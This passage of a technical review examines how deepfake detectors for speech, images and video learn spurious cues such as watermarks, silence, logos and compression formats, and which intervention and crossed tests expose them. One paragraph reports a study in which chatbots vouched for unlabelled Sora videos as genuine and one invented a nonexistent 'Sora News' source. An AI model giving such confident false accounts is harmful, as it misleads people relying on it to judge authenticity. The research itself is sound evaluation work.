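| PerTh | 13% | 19.3 |
| All four | 8% | 15.9 |

The vendor confirmed that its training data contained substantial amounts of speech from Chatterbox and two other synthesisers that add PerTh by default. This explanation fits the controlled experiment well, but nobody outside the company can check it.

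The detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark, and gave them average scores of about 99. It had evidently learned real traces of synthesis as well as the watermark. The shortcut therefore exposed genuine speakers to false accusations without helping fakes get through, so a vendor that measured only missed fakes would not have noticed the problem.

The sample is small, so the increase from 4% to 13% amounts to only nine clips, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher rate runs from about 7% to 21%. If the same 100 clips were used each time, as the paired design suggests, a standard test puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance between 0.4% and 5%, depending on how many clips the detector flagged both times. The increase for PerTh is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

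The other watermarks provide weaker evidence. Müller and Debus suggest that SilentCipher and AudioSeal raised the scores because the training data also contained speech with those watermarks, but the vendor's explanation concerned only PerTh. AudioSeal added only three false positives. The version with all four watermarks, including PerTh, produced fewer false positives than PerTh alone, which is odd if the detector responds mainly to PerTh.

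Müller has a stake in the subject because he works for both the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC and Resemble AI, which makes PerTh and sells deepfake detection. His summary for the company (Müller, 2026), also called *The Watermark Shortcut*, presents PerTh as one example of an industry-wide problem. The result is unfavorable to his employer's watermark but could help a company that sells detectors. The paper doesn't name the vendor it tested. However, the controlled experiment doesn't depend on the vendor's statements, and other researchers can use the released recordings to test more detectors.

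### Watermarks can disturb a detector that never learned them

Watermarking changes the signal, so it can also cause errors through ordinary domain shift. In *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2024) added three image watermarks to real and forged faces and tested detectors that had not learned to associate the watermarks with fakes. The table gives the share of forged faces the detectors caught.

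| Detector | No watermark | MBRS | FaceSigns | SepMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| EfficientNet | 52.7% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 28.3% |
| CNND | 27.9% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 24.1% |

The watermarks made the detectors more likely to classify forged faces as real, the opposite of PerTh's effect on human speech. The detectors still classified at least 98% of the real faces correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the watermarks overlap with the forgery traces and partly hide them. A detector that relies on signs of forgery will classify an image as real when it can't detect them.

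Their remedy, AdvMark, trains the watermark encoder to make detectors more likely to classify each image correctly. This benefit, like that of the codec Kim and colleagues modified to help AASIST, might not extend to forgeries unlike those in the training data.

Some watermarks disrupt detectors more than others. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, tested four existing detectors on the Celeb-DF-v2 face collection. The detectors' AUCs were about 0.98 on the original images, 0.82–0.96 when every image had the MBRS watermark, and 0.57–0.68 when every image had FaceSigns, which left faint visible traces.

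The evidence for speech conflicts. Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, added WavMark to recordings from two ASVspoof 2021 test sets. The equal error rates (EERs) of seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 rose to 29–37%, although most barely changed on three other collections. On one of the ASVspoof 2021 sets, the EER of the XLSR+SLS detector rose from 2.86% to 29.33%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested the same type of detector on the same set with watermarks in three-quarters of the recordings, and its EER rose only from 3.02% to 3.68%. About one recording in eight had WavMark, so an effect as large as Yong's should have raised the EER more.

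Yong and colleagues suggest that detectors rely on fragile cues in the relatively clean ASVspoof 2021 recordings. But their seven detectors had equal error rates ranging from 2.2% to 11.5% on the first set before watermarking, and all ended up within 1.5 points of one another afterward. Such different networks seem unlikely to react so uniformly to a faint watermark. Some other change in the processed files may be responsible. These very high error rates deserve caution until someone repeats the test.

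### Visible logos on generated video

Some video generators add a visible logo to their videos. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) collected 3,000 real videos without logos and 3,500 generated ones from Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and KLing. It evaluated ten detectors, nearly all trained on part of this collection, then removed the logos from 700 generated test videos and added a Sora 2 logo to 600 real ones. The table gives the accuracy of some of the detectors.

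| Detector | Generated, original | Generated, logo removed | Real, original | Real, logo added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | 69.3% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| MViT V2 | 76.4% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| D3 | 69.5% | 63.0% | 74.9% | 67.5% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 83.4% | 85.0% |

Removing the logo lowered the detection rate of all ten detectors by 3.7 to 9.4 points. For the four detectors with results for each generator, the drop was 11–14 points on Sora 2, whose logo was the most prominent, and 3–6 points on Pika and Open-Sora 2. Adding a logo to real videos lowered accuracy by 6.4 to 9.0 points for eight detectors and made no statistically significant difference for the other two.

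Removing a logo also alters the picture underneath, so as a control, Wang and colleagues applied the same editing to an equally large patch elsewhere and left the logo in place. Detection fell by only 1.4–2.0 points in the six detectors they checked, so the editing explains only a small part of the loss from removing the logo. They report no comparable control for the real videos, such as adding an unrelated logo, so some detectors may react to any overlay.

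D3 measures irregularities in motion and doesn't learn from labelled fakes, so it can't have learned to associate logos with fakes. Yet it lost about as much accuracy as the trained detectors. A logo apparently changes the motion that D3 measures, and logos may affect the trained detectors in the same way. The drops in accuracy are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much the trained detectors relied on a learned shortcut.

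Chatbots rely on the same logo more openly. For NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos and asked two questions about each. With the logo, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 30% of its answers, ChatGPT in 7.5% and Gemini in none. Without it, the rates were 95%, 92.5% and 78%. The chatbots often cited the logo as evidence, which is reasonable. The mistake was to vouch for videos that didn't have one. (Grok once took the logo to mean that a clip came from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.)

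### Adding watermarks to both classes

The most direct remedy is to make the watermark equally common in real and fake training data. Müller and Debus trained AASIST on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings and a copy of the whole set with the PerTh watermark added to every recording, human and synthetic. Half of each class then had the watermark, so its presence no longer predicted the label.

On unmarked speech, the retrained detector's EER was 14.4% on ASVspoof 2019, 14.6% on ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% on In-the-Wild, close to the control's on all three. Adding PerTh to human speech now changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point.

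Müller and Debus tested this remedy only with PerTh, and there is reason to doubt that it would protect against other watermarks. Zhang and colleagues added a mixture of nine watermarks to half of their training recordings in both classes, with inconsistent results. One detector's EER on unmarked ASVspoof 2021 deepfake recordings fell from 5.86% to 2.66%, but on another unmarked part of that benchmark it rose from 0.73% to 3.84%. When three-quarters of the test recordings had unfamiliar watermarks, XLSR+SLS had an EER of 10.21% with this training and 9.94% without it.

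These results are consistent with the success with PerTh, because the two experiments address different problems. The detectors that Zhang and colleagues started with had no watermark shortcut, only some sensitivity to altered sound. Adding a watermark to both human and fake recordings can break its association with fakes, but it doesn't make a detector robust to watermarks in general. Developers also have to know which watermarks are in their data and have the watermarking software, which a company may not share. Training on fakes that never had a watermark avoids the problem, but is difficult for anyone who collects fakes from the internet.

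Retraining only partly solved the problem with visible logos. Wang and colleagues added generated videos without logos and real videos with logos to the training data. The two detectors they retrained recovered between 3.4 and 3.8 points, less than half of what each had lost. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the added generated videos had all gone through the logo-removal software, and the detectors could have learned its traces as a new sign of a fake.

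### Why the watermark check should be separate

Müller and Debus recommend a detector that relies only on traces of synthesis, alongside a separate check for watermarks. They accept that a watermark can be informative when nobody is trying to deceive, but argue that a detector's designers can't assume this, because an attacker can add or remove a watermark.

Watermark checks and detectors are useful in different cases. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) examined 200 images that people had posted on X as the work of an OpenAI model, and 200 older photographs. OpenAI's check found the SynthID watermark in 36 of the AI images and none of the photographs. The AI images dated from the week when OpenAI was introducing the watermark. None of the 145 posted before 25 April 2026 had it, but 36 of the 55 posted later did. X had removed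 the signed metadata from all the AI images. Three of the four detectors caught 80–85% of the AI images, but two of those three also flagged 11% and 19% of the photographs.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that content is authentic. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a file without a detectable signal may still be AI-generated, for example because editing damaged the watermark or another company's model made the file. A watermark also doesn't prove that the content is invented. OpenAI says its checking tool looks for signs that OpenAI's tools "processed" a file, which could presumably include a genuine photograph that someone had edited with them.

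Separate results also help people judge how much evidence they have. When Ali counted a positive result from any one of the four detectors or the SynthID check as enough to flag an image, the false positive rate was 28%. Requiring two positive results reduced it to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the AI images. This works only if the methods don't make the same mistakes. If a detector has learned the watermark, someone who adds that watermark to a genuine recording can trigger both the detector and the watermark check. An investigator would see two methods agree without realising that both had responded to the same signal.

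### Could signed photographs create the opposite shortcut?

Some cameras now attach signed metadata to photographs to help show that they are authentic. Google's Pixel 10 phone does this in the C2PA format, according to daily.dev's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. If such photographs become common in training data, a detector might learn to treat signed photographs as real and then flag genuine ones that lack a signature. This is an inference from the watermark experiments, not an experimental result.

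The direct form of this shortcut seems fairly easy to avoid. Signed metadata is separate from the picture, so a detector that receives only pixels can't read it. A detector that receives the whole file could, but developers can remove the metadata from every file before training. OpenAI signs its generated images too, so the presence of a signature wouldn't reliably distinguish real images from generated ones, though the signer's name might.

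An indirect cue would be harder to notice. Curators who want photographs whose origin is certain may prefer signed ones, and many of these will come from a few recent phones. The detector could then learn how those phones sharpen, compress and resize pictures, and mistake an authentic photograph from an old camera for a fake. Removing the metadata wouldn't help, because these traces are in the pixels. To prevent this, the real class would also need verified photographs from older and unsigned cameras.

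## Which tests reveal that a detector relies on a spurious cue?

Müller and Debus sent a commercial detector the same recordings with and without a watermark, and found signs that it used the watermark as a shortcut. Most evaluations can't support such a specific conclusion. Some tests show that a dataset contains a cue, some show that a detector uses it, and others show only that a detector's accuracy doesn't carry over to new material.

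### Is there a cue in the dataset?

A surface probe can reveal a spurious cue in a collection without using a detector. If file size, frame types or the rate of line breaks alone predicts the label, the collection contains such a cue.

In a similar test for speech, Rubio and colleagues took eleven measurements of every recording and calculated how far the values differed between human and spoofed speech. Measurements of non-speech separated the two classes strongly in both the training and test data of ASVspoof 2019. The separation nearly vanished in the ASVspoof 5 test data, from which the organisers had trimmed non-speech. A detector trained on the 2019 data could therefore depend on a cue that the newest test set doesn't contain.

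A probe with richer inputs is harder to interpret. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer of large general-purpose networks, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. On the video benchmark AIGVDBench, the best layer reached an AUC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best specialised detector. On Celeb-DF++, a face-forgery benchmark, the figures were 79.7% and 83.0%. On ASVspoof 2019, the probe's equal error rate (EER) was 4.8%, compared with 4.0% for the best single system in the original competition.

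Pagon and colleagues conclude that high scores on these benchmarks largely reflect a general understanding of video, images or sound instead of forensic skill. That goes further than the evidence, because a general-purpose network may also represent real generation artifacts. In Elabid and Arar's experiment, a simple classifier on WavLM's features still had an EER of 6% after they trimmed the silence from the ends of the recordings. Pagon and colleagues' audit does show that a specialised detector's high score needn't reflect any special skill, but testing whether the signal behind that score is spurious requires changing the signal.

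### Does the detector respond when the cue changes?

An intervention test alters one suspected cue, keeps the item's origin the same and measures how the detector's output changes. The watermark experiments and the layout edits in the last chapter on text both worked this way. Rubio and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such tests with a graphical model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

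The diagram separates lasting traces of synthesis, such as a vocoder's irregularities, from incidental ones, such as habitual pauses and peak level, and from the effects of the phone line or codec. Ideally, the detector's internal representation would depend only on the lasting traces.

Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has learned a shortcut if two conditions hold. An incidental property must predict the label in the training data, which a surface probe can establish, and the detector's representation must still vary with that property when the lasting traces stay the same. Nobody can observe those traces directly, but researchers can test the second condition by adding silence to a finished recording, which can't change the traces the vocoder left in the speech. If performance then falls, the detector presumably depended on the silence.

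They tested five versions of a detector built on the speech network XLS-R. The interventions were:

- four seconds of digital silence or white noise, added at the start or the end
- filters that removed frequencies of 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz, and a reduction of the sampling rate to 8 kHz
- white noise over the whole recording, at three strengths
- two changes of peak level

They measured a detection cost, which combines missed fakes and false positives according to how much each is assumed to matter. The threshold stayed where it had been best for the unaltered recordings, and they reported each change in relative terms:

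relative rise = (cost after the change − cost before) ÷ cost before

The largest relative rises in cost from padding exceeded 60, but they came from a detector whose cost was only 0.004 before padding, so dividing by it makes even a moderate increase look enormous. The table shows the effect of adding four seconds of digital silence to the start of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019. The last column is calculated from the other two.

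| Detector's training | Cost before | Relative rise | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, XLS-R's weights frozen | 0.109 | 1.43 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data, with silence trimming and other alterations | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, with the same alterations | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The first two detectors ended at the same cost, although their relative increases in cost differ by a factor of 45. Rubio and colleagues describe the detectors trained with silence trimming as fully decoupled from the cue. Yet the cost rose by about 0.10 both for the one in the third row and for the detector in the fourth row, which they say still uses the shortcut.

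The same arithmetic weakens another of their findings. White noise at the start of the fakes gave the second detector a relative rise of 65.95 on ASVspoof 2019 and only 0.67 on ASVspoof 2021. They take this as a sign that the cue had lost most of its effect, but the absolute rises were about 0.26 and 0.20.

The result for padding at the start is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't say whether the silence was added before or after the audio was cut to the roughly four seconds these detectors take. If the software added four seconds of silence and then kept only the first four seconds, it discarded nearly all the speech, and no detector could have worked. Padding at the end leaves the opening speech in place. It still gave the second detector a relative rise of 43.73, so that detector's dependence on non-speech is probably real.

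(The changes of peak level had little effect, but the detectors' own software normalises the peak level of every recording, so this was a weak test of that cue.)

### Why changes to the speech itself are harder to interpret

Rubio and colleagues conclude that changes to non-speech did the most damage, which is true of four of the five detectors when the researchers altered only the fakes. When they also altered the human recordings, padding was the most damaging change for only one detector. Removing everything below 2 kHz did the most damage to three of the others and raised one detector's detection cost from 0.109 to about 1.85.

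This larger effect is weaker evidence of a shortcut. Frequencies below 2 kHz carry much of the energy in speech, so the filter may have removed real traces of synthesis. The filter also produces recordings unlike any in the training data. A detector that uses no shortcuts could fail for either reason.

Three of the five detectors seem to have treated muffled human speech as synthetic. Filtering only the fakes slightly lowered their detection cost. The cost rose only when the human recordings were filtered too, so the new errors must have been mostly false positives. These results poorly fit the explanation that Rubio and colleagues prefer, which is that the filter hid traces of synthesis. In that case, filtering only the fakes should have helped them pass as human.

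Comparing several detectors can help. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) muted one frequency band at a time. Removing everything below 0.8 kHz raised the EER on fake speech from 21.2% to 32.5% for a detector built on XLS-R, but by only two to four percentage points for three others. The detectors evidently use different frequencies, but muting can't show whether the evidence in those frequencies is spurious.

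Rubio and colleagues suggest that domain shift can also be recognised by its effect across detectors, since it should hurt them all about equally. The GSM phone codec raised the detection cost of two very different detectors by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. But the largest increase for any combination of detector and codec was 406%, so the effect is far from uniform, and I wouldn't diagnose domain shift from this sign alone.

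### Why a standard robustness test misses a bias

The usual robustness test for an image detector compresses every test image, real and fake, and reports the new accuracy. Suppose a detector has learned nothing except that compressed images are real, and another has learned the opposite rule. These are their accuracies on equal numbers of real and fake images:

| Real images | Fake images | "Compressed means real" | "Compressed means fake" |
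|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 50% | 50% |
| Compressed | Compressed | 50% | 50% |
| Compressed | Original | 100% | 0% |
| Original | Compressed | 0% | 100% |

A standard test covers only the first two rows, where the opposite rules give identical results. A crossed test adds the rows in which real and fake images were processed differently. The watermark experiment used the same four combinations, and Kim and colleagues' one-class compression test for speech uses the same idea.

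BIAS-ID, the framework by Ricker and colleagues, works with the detector's scores, which run from 0 for real to 1 for fake:

score shift = score after the change − score before the change

They average the shifts separately for real and fake images. If compression merely hides the evidence, real images should move up towards 0.5 and fakes down towards it, so the two averages roughly cancel. If both averages move the same way, the detector is treating compression itself as evidence. To summarise a whole range of compression strengths, they add the two averages at each strength, drop the sign and take the mean:

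overall sensitivity = mean of |average real shift + average fake shift|

The result lies between 0 and 2. The demonstration used the two deliberately biased detectors from the first section and a third with balanced training. Each learned from 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes.

| Training images | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
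| Real compressed, fake not | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Fake compressed, real not | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

In the crossed test, the balanced detector stayed accurate for every combination of compression levels, while the accuracy of the other two varied strongly.

They then tested six published detectors on 1,000 uncompressed photographs and on images that several generators had made to match them. These are the results for JPEG:

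| Detector | Average shift, real | Average shift, fake | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

AIDE is about as biased as the detector that Ricker and colleagues trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. JPEG compression lowered its average score for real photographs by 0.547, so the uncompressed originals must have averaged above 0.5, on the "fake" side of the usual threshold. JPEG could not have lowered these scores by removing generation artifacts, because real photographs have none. AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the same pairing as in GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs. This difference in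 format is the most likely source of the bias, although Ricker and colleagues point instead to AIDE's use of frequency information, which JPEG alters.

A robustness test would have given AIDE a good report. Its average accuracy and AUC on these images actually improved with compression.

B-Free, which was trained on aligned data, was the least sensitive to JPEG compression. None of the six detectors was free of bias across all the image changes tested, which also included WebP compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. SPAI's average score for fakes fell from 0.87 in colour to almost zero in greyscale. Rotation affected every detector, probably because few developers rotate their training images.

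The overall figure can suggest a spurious cue even when the detector has learned none. A detector that labels an image "real" whenever it finds no sign of AI will give damaged fakes lower scores and leave the scores of real images almost unchanged, so the two averages don't cancel. A shift among real images towards "real", as with AIDE, is much harder to explain without a spurious cue. The method also can't test for content bias, since nobody can change a photograph's subject without changing anything else.

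### What attribution maps add

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a detector's score. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls explainability the property most useful to a detector's users, and a map seems to provide it without the tester having to guess a cue in advance.

One common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a detector gives a recording a score of 0.2 when both speech and silence are hidden, 0.3 with speech alone, 0.7 with silence alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the silence raises the score by 0.5 if the speech is hidden and by 0.6 if it isn't, so SHAP credits the silence with the average, 0.55. It credits the speech with 0.15, the average of 0.1 and 0.2. The two credits add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

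A spectrogram, which shows sound by time and frequency, has thousands of cells, and there are far too many combinations of them to calculate. Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*, therefore used an approximation that treats the cells as independent and the network as roughly linear. In one ASVspoof 2019 recording, the detector PC-DARTS drew mostly on the non-speech parts, while 2D-Res-TSSDNet drew more on the speech. PC-DARTS's map was noisy, and Ge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the method, so the maps don't establish how either detector usually behaves.

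Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, went further by checking their maps with interventions. They compared three detectors that use WavLM's features. They made the maps with integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from the average representation of human speech to that of the recording. It measures how sensitive the score is to each part at every step, then adds up the results. Three researchers then spent about 40 hours in total listening to 100 ASVspoof 5 recordings and describing the sounds in the highlighted parts.

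The maps suggested that AASIST relied mainly on silence and background noise, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and gaps in the spectrum. To test this, Staněk and colleagues altered WavLM's representations of the whole evaluation set. They replaced most of each silence with the average silence from human recordings in one test, and smoothed over the loudest speech in another. The table gives the EER and, in brackets, the share of fakes accepted at the original threshold.

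| Detector | Unaltered | Silence replaced | Loud speech smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.1% (4.1%) | 5.1% (99.99%) | 17.8% (22.4%) |
| CA-MHFA | 5.3% (5.3%) | 5.3% (5.5%) | 5.2% (5.1%) |
| SLS | 4.0% (4.0%) | 4.5% (47.0%) | 4.0% (5.6%) |

With the silence replaced, AASIST accepted virtually every fake, which confirms that silence strongly influences its scores. But its EER rose by only one point, so it still ranked fakes above human speech almost as well as before, and a new threshold would have restored most of its accuracy. AASIST therefore relied on silence for its verdicts but largely not for telling the classes apart. A study would have to report both the EER and the share of fakes accepted to show this.

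The test of loud speech didn't confirm the map for CA-MHFA. That detector's EER should have risen most but didn't rise at all, while AASIST's more than quadrupled. Staněk and colleagues suggest that CA-MHFA switched to other sounds and that AASIST reacted to the edit itself. A simpler explanation may be that the edit left many of the sounds highlighted by the map unchanged, since sounds such as "s" are usually quieter than vowels.

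*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) maps detectors' responses to individual speech sounds, but states that its method doesn't establish direct causes, because a highlighted sound may only accompany the property the detector relies on. Such a map is therefore best used to choose which intervention to try. Most mapping methods also need access to the network's internals, which commercial vendors rarely give.

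### Tests on other collections and on circulating content

A detector's accuracy may fall on a new collection because a spurious cue is missing, or because the generator, language or codec is unfamiliar. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known example. It uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public. The table gives the best AUC in each group. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

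| | Open detectors, as released | Open detectors, fine-tuned | Commercial detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

On their original test sets, the nine open detectors behind the first column had AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned correlations specific to academic data. Domain shift clearly caused some of the loss, though. Two of the video detectors were 21 points less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos, and fine-tuning cut this gap to about 5 points. The large gains from fine-tuning are ambiguous, because the training and test data came from the same collection and could share new spurious cues.

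An advantage of this way of collecting is that real and fake content arrived by much the same route, because somebody had suspected nearly every item, including the authentic ones. By contrast, *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) reports that the curators of WildRF, an image benchmark from social media, found real images through hashtags such as #nofilter and #streetphotography and fakes through hashtags such as #midjourney. A detector could do well on WildRF by recognising the subjects that street photographers tend to post.

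The labels favour commercial audio detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. When they couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fabrication and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

An AUC below 0.5 can reveal that a detector relies on a misleading cue, since a detector with no useful evidence should score near 0.5. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.42 to 0.62 for twelve image detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 detection challenge. At a 5% false positive rate, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. The researchers had first reproduced published results on an older benchmark, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the low scores. Five of the detectors were reliably below 0.5, so they must have responded to something associated with the wrong label in this collection. The AUCs don't show what it was.

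Averages can also suggest the wrong cause. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi tested four detectors on recordings in which the speech and the background sound could each be real or fake. Fake speech seemed much harder to detect than fake background sound, with EERs of 21–24% against 8–13%. Separating the results by source showed that most of the difference came from one unfamiliar podcast generator, on which the EER for fake speech was 37–50%. On two sources that also appeared in the training data, it was below 10%.

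### A successor with pairs built in

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, mostly in connection with news events and false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Reviewers checked the evidence for every label and used no detector to choose the images. Ten dedicated image detectors scored 50–67% in balanced accuracy. PE-518, a detector that Yu and colleagues trained, averaged 95% on eight older benchmarks and 61% on this one. General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, led by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 79%, though some may have seen these widely shared images during training.

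The most useful part of the study by Yu and colleagues is an intervention test on circulating content. For 126 fakes that had appeared inside posts or collages, they compared detection on the whole file with detection on a version cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the average detection rate of the dedicated detectors by 5 points and lowered that of the general-purpose models by 13. The general-purpose models had evidently relied on what surrounded the picture, since their rate fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the event, but rose by 1 point on the 35 where it removed neither.

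Another comparison used 20 edited photographs and their originals. In 17 of the pairs, most of the 24 models accepted both versions as real.

WildAIGC-Bench may itself contain a spurious cue. Three news websites supplied 458 of the 638 photographs, while the largest sources of fakes were fact-checking sites. News organisations resize and compress pictures in their own ways, so the false positive rates may not hold for photographs from elsewhere. A detector trained on the collection could also learn to recognise those three publishers.

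### What each design can and can't establish

| Design | What stays the same | What it reveals | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface probe | The dataset | A cue that predicts the label | Whether any detector uses it | Labelled files |
| Change to one cue | Each item's origin and, ideally, its real evidence | Whether a finished detector responds to the cue | Cues nobody changes | Verdicts, preferably scores |
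| Crossed test | The detector and the items | Which way a processing difference pushes verdicts | Differences in content | Verdicts, preferably scores |
| Retraining without a cue | Network design and settings | What the network can learn without the cue | What a released detector uses | Training code and data |
| Real-versus-real baseline | The label, since every item is real | Whether features identify the collection | Cues that both collections share | Usually internal features |
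| Attribution map | The detector and the item | Where to look for a cue | Whether the highlighted evidence is spurious | Usually network internals |
| Another collection | The detector and its threshold | Whether accuracy carries over | Why it fell | Verdicts and labels |
| Circulating content | The detector and its threshold | Accuracy on what people share | Why it fell, and errors in the labels | Verdicts and verified origins |

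### A minimum sequence for an outsider with an API

A journalist, a regulator or a school considering a purchase can usually only upload a file through an API and receive a verdict, perhaps with a score. They can't retrain the detector or produce most attribution maps, but they can still run the more informative tests.

1. **Collect items of certain origin.** Take authentic recordings, photographs or texts from several unrelated sources, including some that the evaluator made and never published. Generate fakes with several programs, matching them to the authentic items in subject, length and format. Run a surface probe on the result. If file size or duration predicts the label, fix that first.
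2. **Record the unaltered results.** Use the vendor's threshold, because that is what customers will use. Send some files twice to check that the answers are stable, and note the date and version.
3. **Change one property at a time in the authentic items.** For speech, add and remove silence, compress the file and add a common watermark. For images, change the format, compression and size. For text, change only the layout. Include a placebo that passes through the same software with as little change as possible. Count how many verdicts flip in each direction.
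4. **Make the same changes to the fakes and compare the crossed combinations.** This needs no further queries, since the evaluator already has a result for every version of every item.
5. **Keep the threshold and test new material.** Use at least two other sources of authentic items and some circulating content with a documented origin. Report each source and generator separately.

With 100 authentic items and 100 fakes, each in its original form, a placebo and four altered versions, steps 2 to 4 take 1,200 queries, plus the repeats. Cost can limit testing, and Chandra and colleagues couldn't afford to run all 22 commercial models on their whole collection. Small samples can reveal severe problems but are much worse at ruling out small ones. With 50 photographs and 50 fakes per generator, Ricker and colleagues' estimate of AIDE's sensitivity to JPEG was already 1.13, close to the final 1.07.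 But if none of 100 authentic items flips to "fake", the true flip rate could still be about 3%, which would affect many people at a bank or a large university.

No sequence of tests can rule out an unknown cue, because an evaluator can change only the properties they have thought of, and a file has indefinitely many others. Singh and colleagues found the mismatched quantisation tables in their own test data only after a reviewer asked about compression. Testing on more collections helps if they lack the hidden cue, but an evaluator who doesn't know what the cue is can't check whether they do.

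Changing one property at a time can also miss a detector's reliance on spurious cues when any one of them is enough to trigger it. Suppose a detector flags a voice recording as fake if it has no opening silence or if its peak level is exactly the synthesiser's default. If a fake has both cues, adding silence doesn't change the result because the peak level still triggers the detector, and changing only the peak level fails for the same reason. Both tests would suggest that the detector doesn't rely on these cues, even though it uses nothing else. Testing pairs of changes would reveal the problem, but ten properties make 45 pairs, and finding a detector that relies on three such cues could mean testing 120 sets of three.

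## What follows when schools, newsrooms and investigators act on a detector's verdict?

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even if it has learned no spurious cue. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and its detector catches 90 of the fakes. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 authentic videos, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If the false positive rate on this platform's videos is really 15%, the detector flags 1,485 authentic videos, and only about 6% of its alarms are correct.

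The table gives the share of correct alarms for other conditions, always assuming that the detector catches 90% of fakes.

| Share of items that are fake | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 86% |

A fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips may be near the bottom row, and so may a university, since many students now use AI. But even if half of 10,000 essays are AI-written and the false positive rate is only 1%, the detector flags 50 human-written essays.

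### Errors that fall on the same people

An average false-positive rate can hide very uneven errors. Suppose 95% of a bank's customers call over ordinary phone lines, and 5% use an app whose codec the detector mistakes for a sign of synthetic speech. If the detector flags 1% of the first group's calls and 81% of the second's, the average is 5%. A customer flagged on the app will probably be flagged again on the next call, because the codec hasn't changed.

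A second detector may not help if it shares the first one's weakness. If two detectors each flagged a random 5% of authentic calls, both would flag the same call 0.25% of the time. With 1% of calls fake, requiring both to agree would make about 77% of alarms correct. But if the codec makes both detectors more likely to flag authentic calls, and their errors are otherwise independent, they both flag about 3.3% of authentic calls and only 20% of alarms are correct.

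Detectors trained on similar data are likely to share weaknesses. Many image datasets store real photographs as JPEGs and fakes as PNGs, and many face-swap detectors are trained on FaceForensics++. Buyers usually can't inspect a commercial detector's training data, so it's hard to tell whether two products' verdicts are independent.

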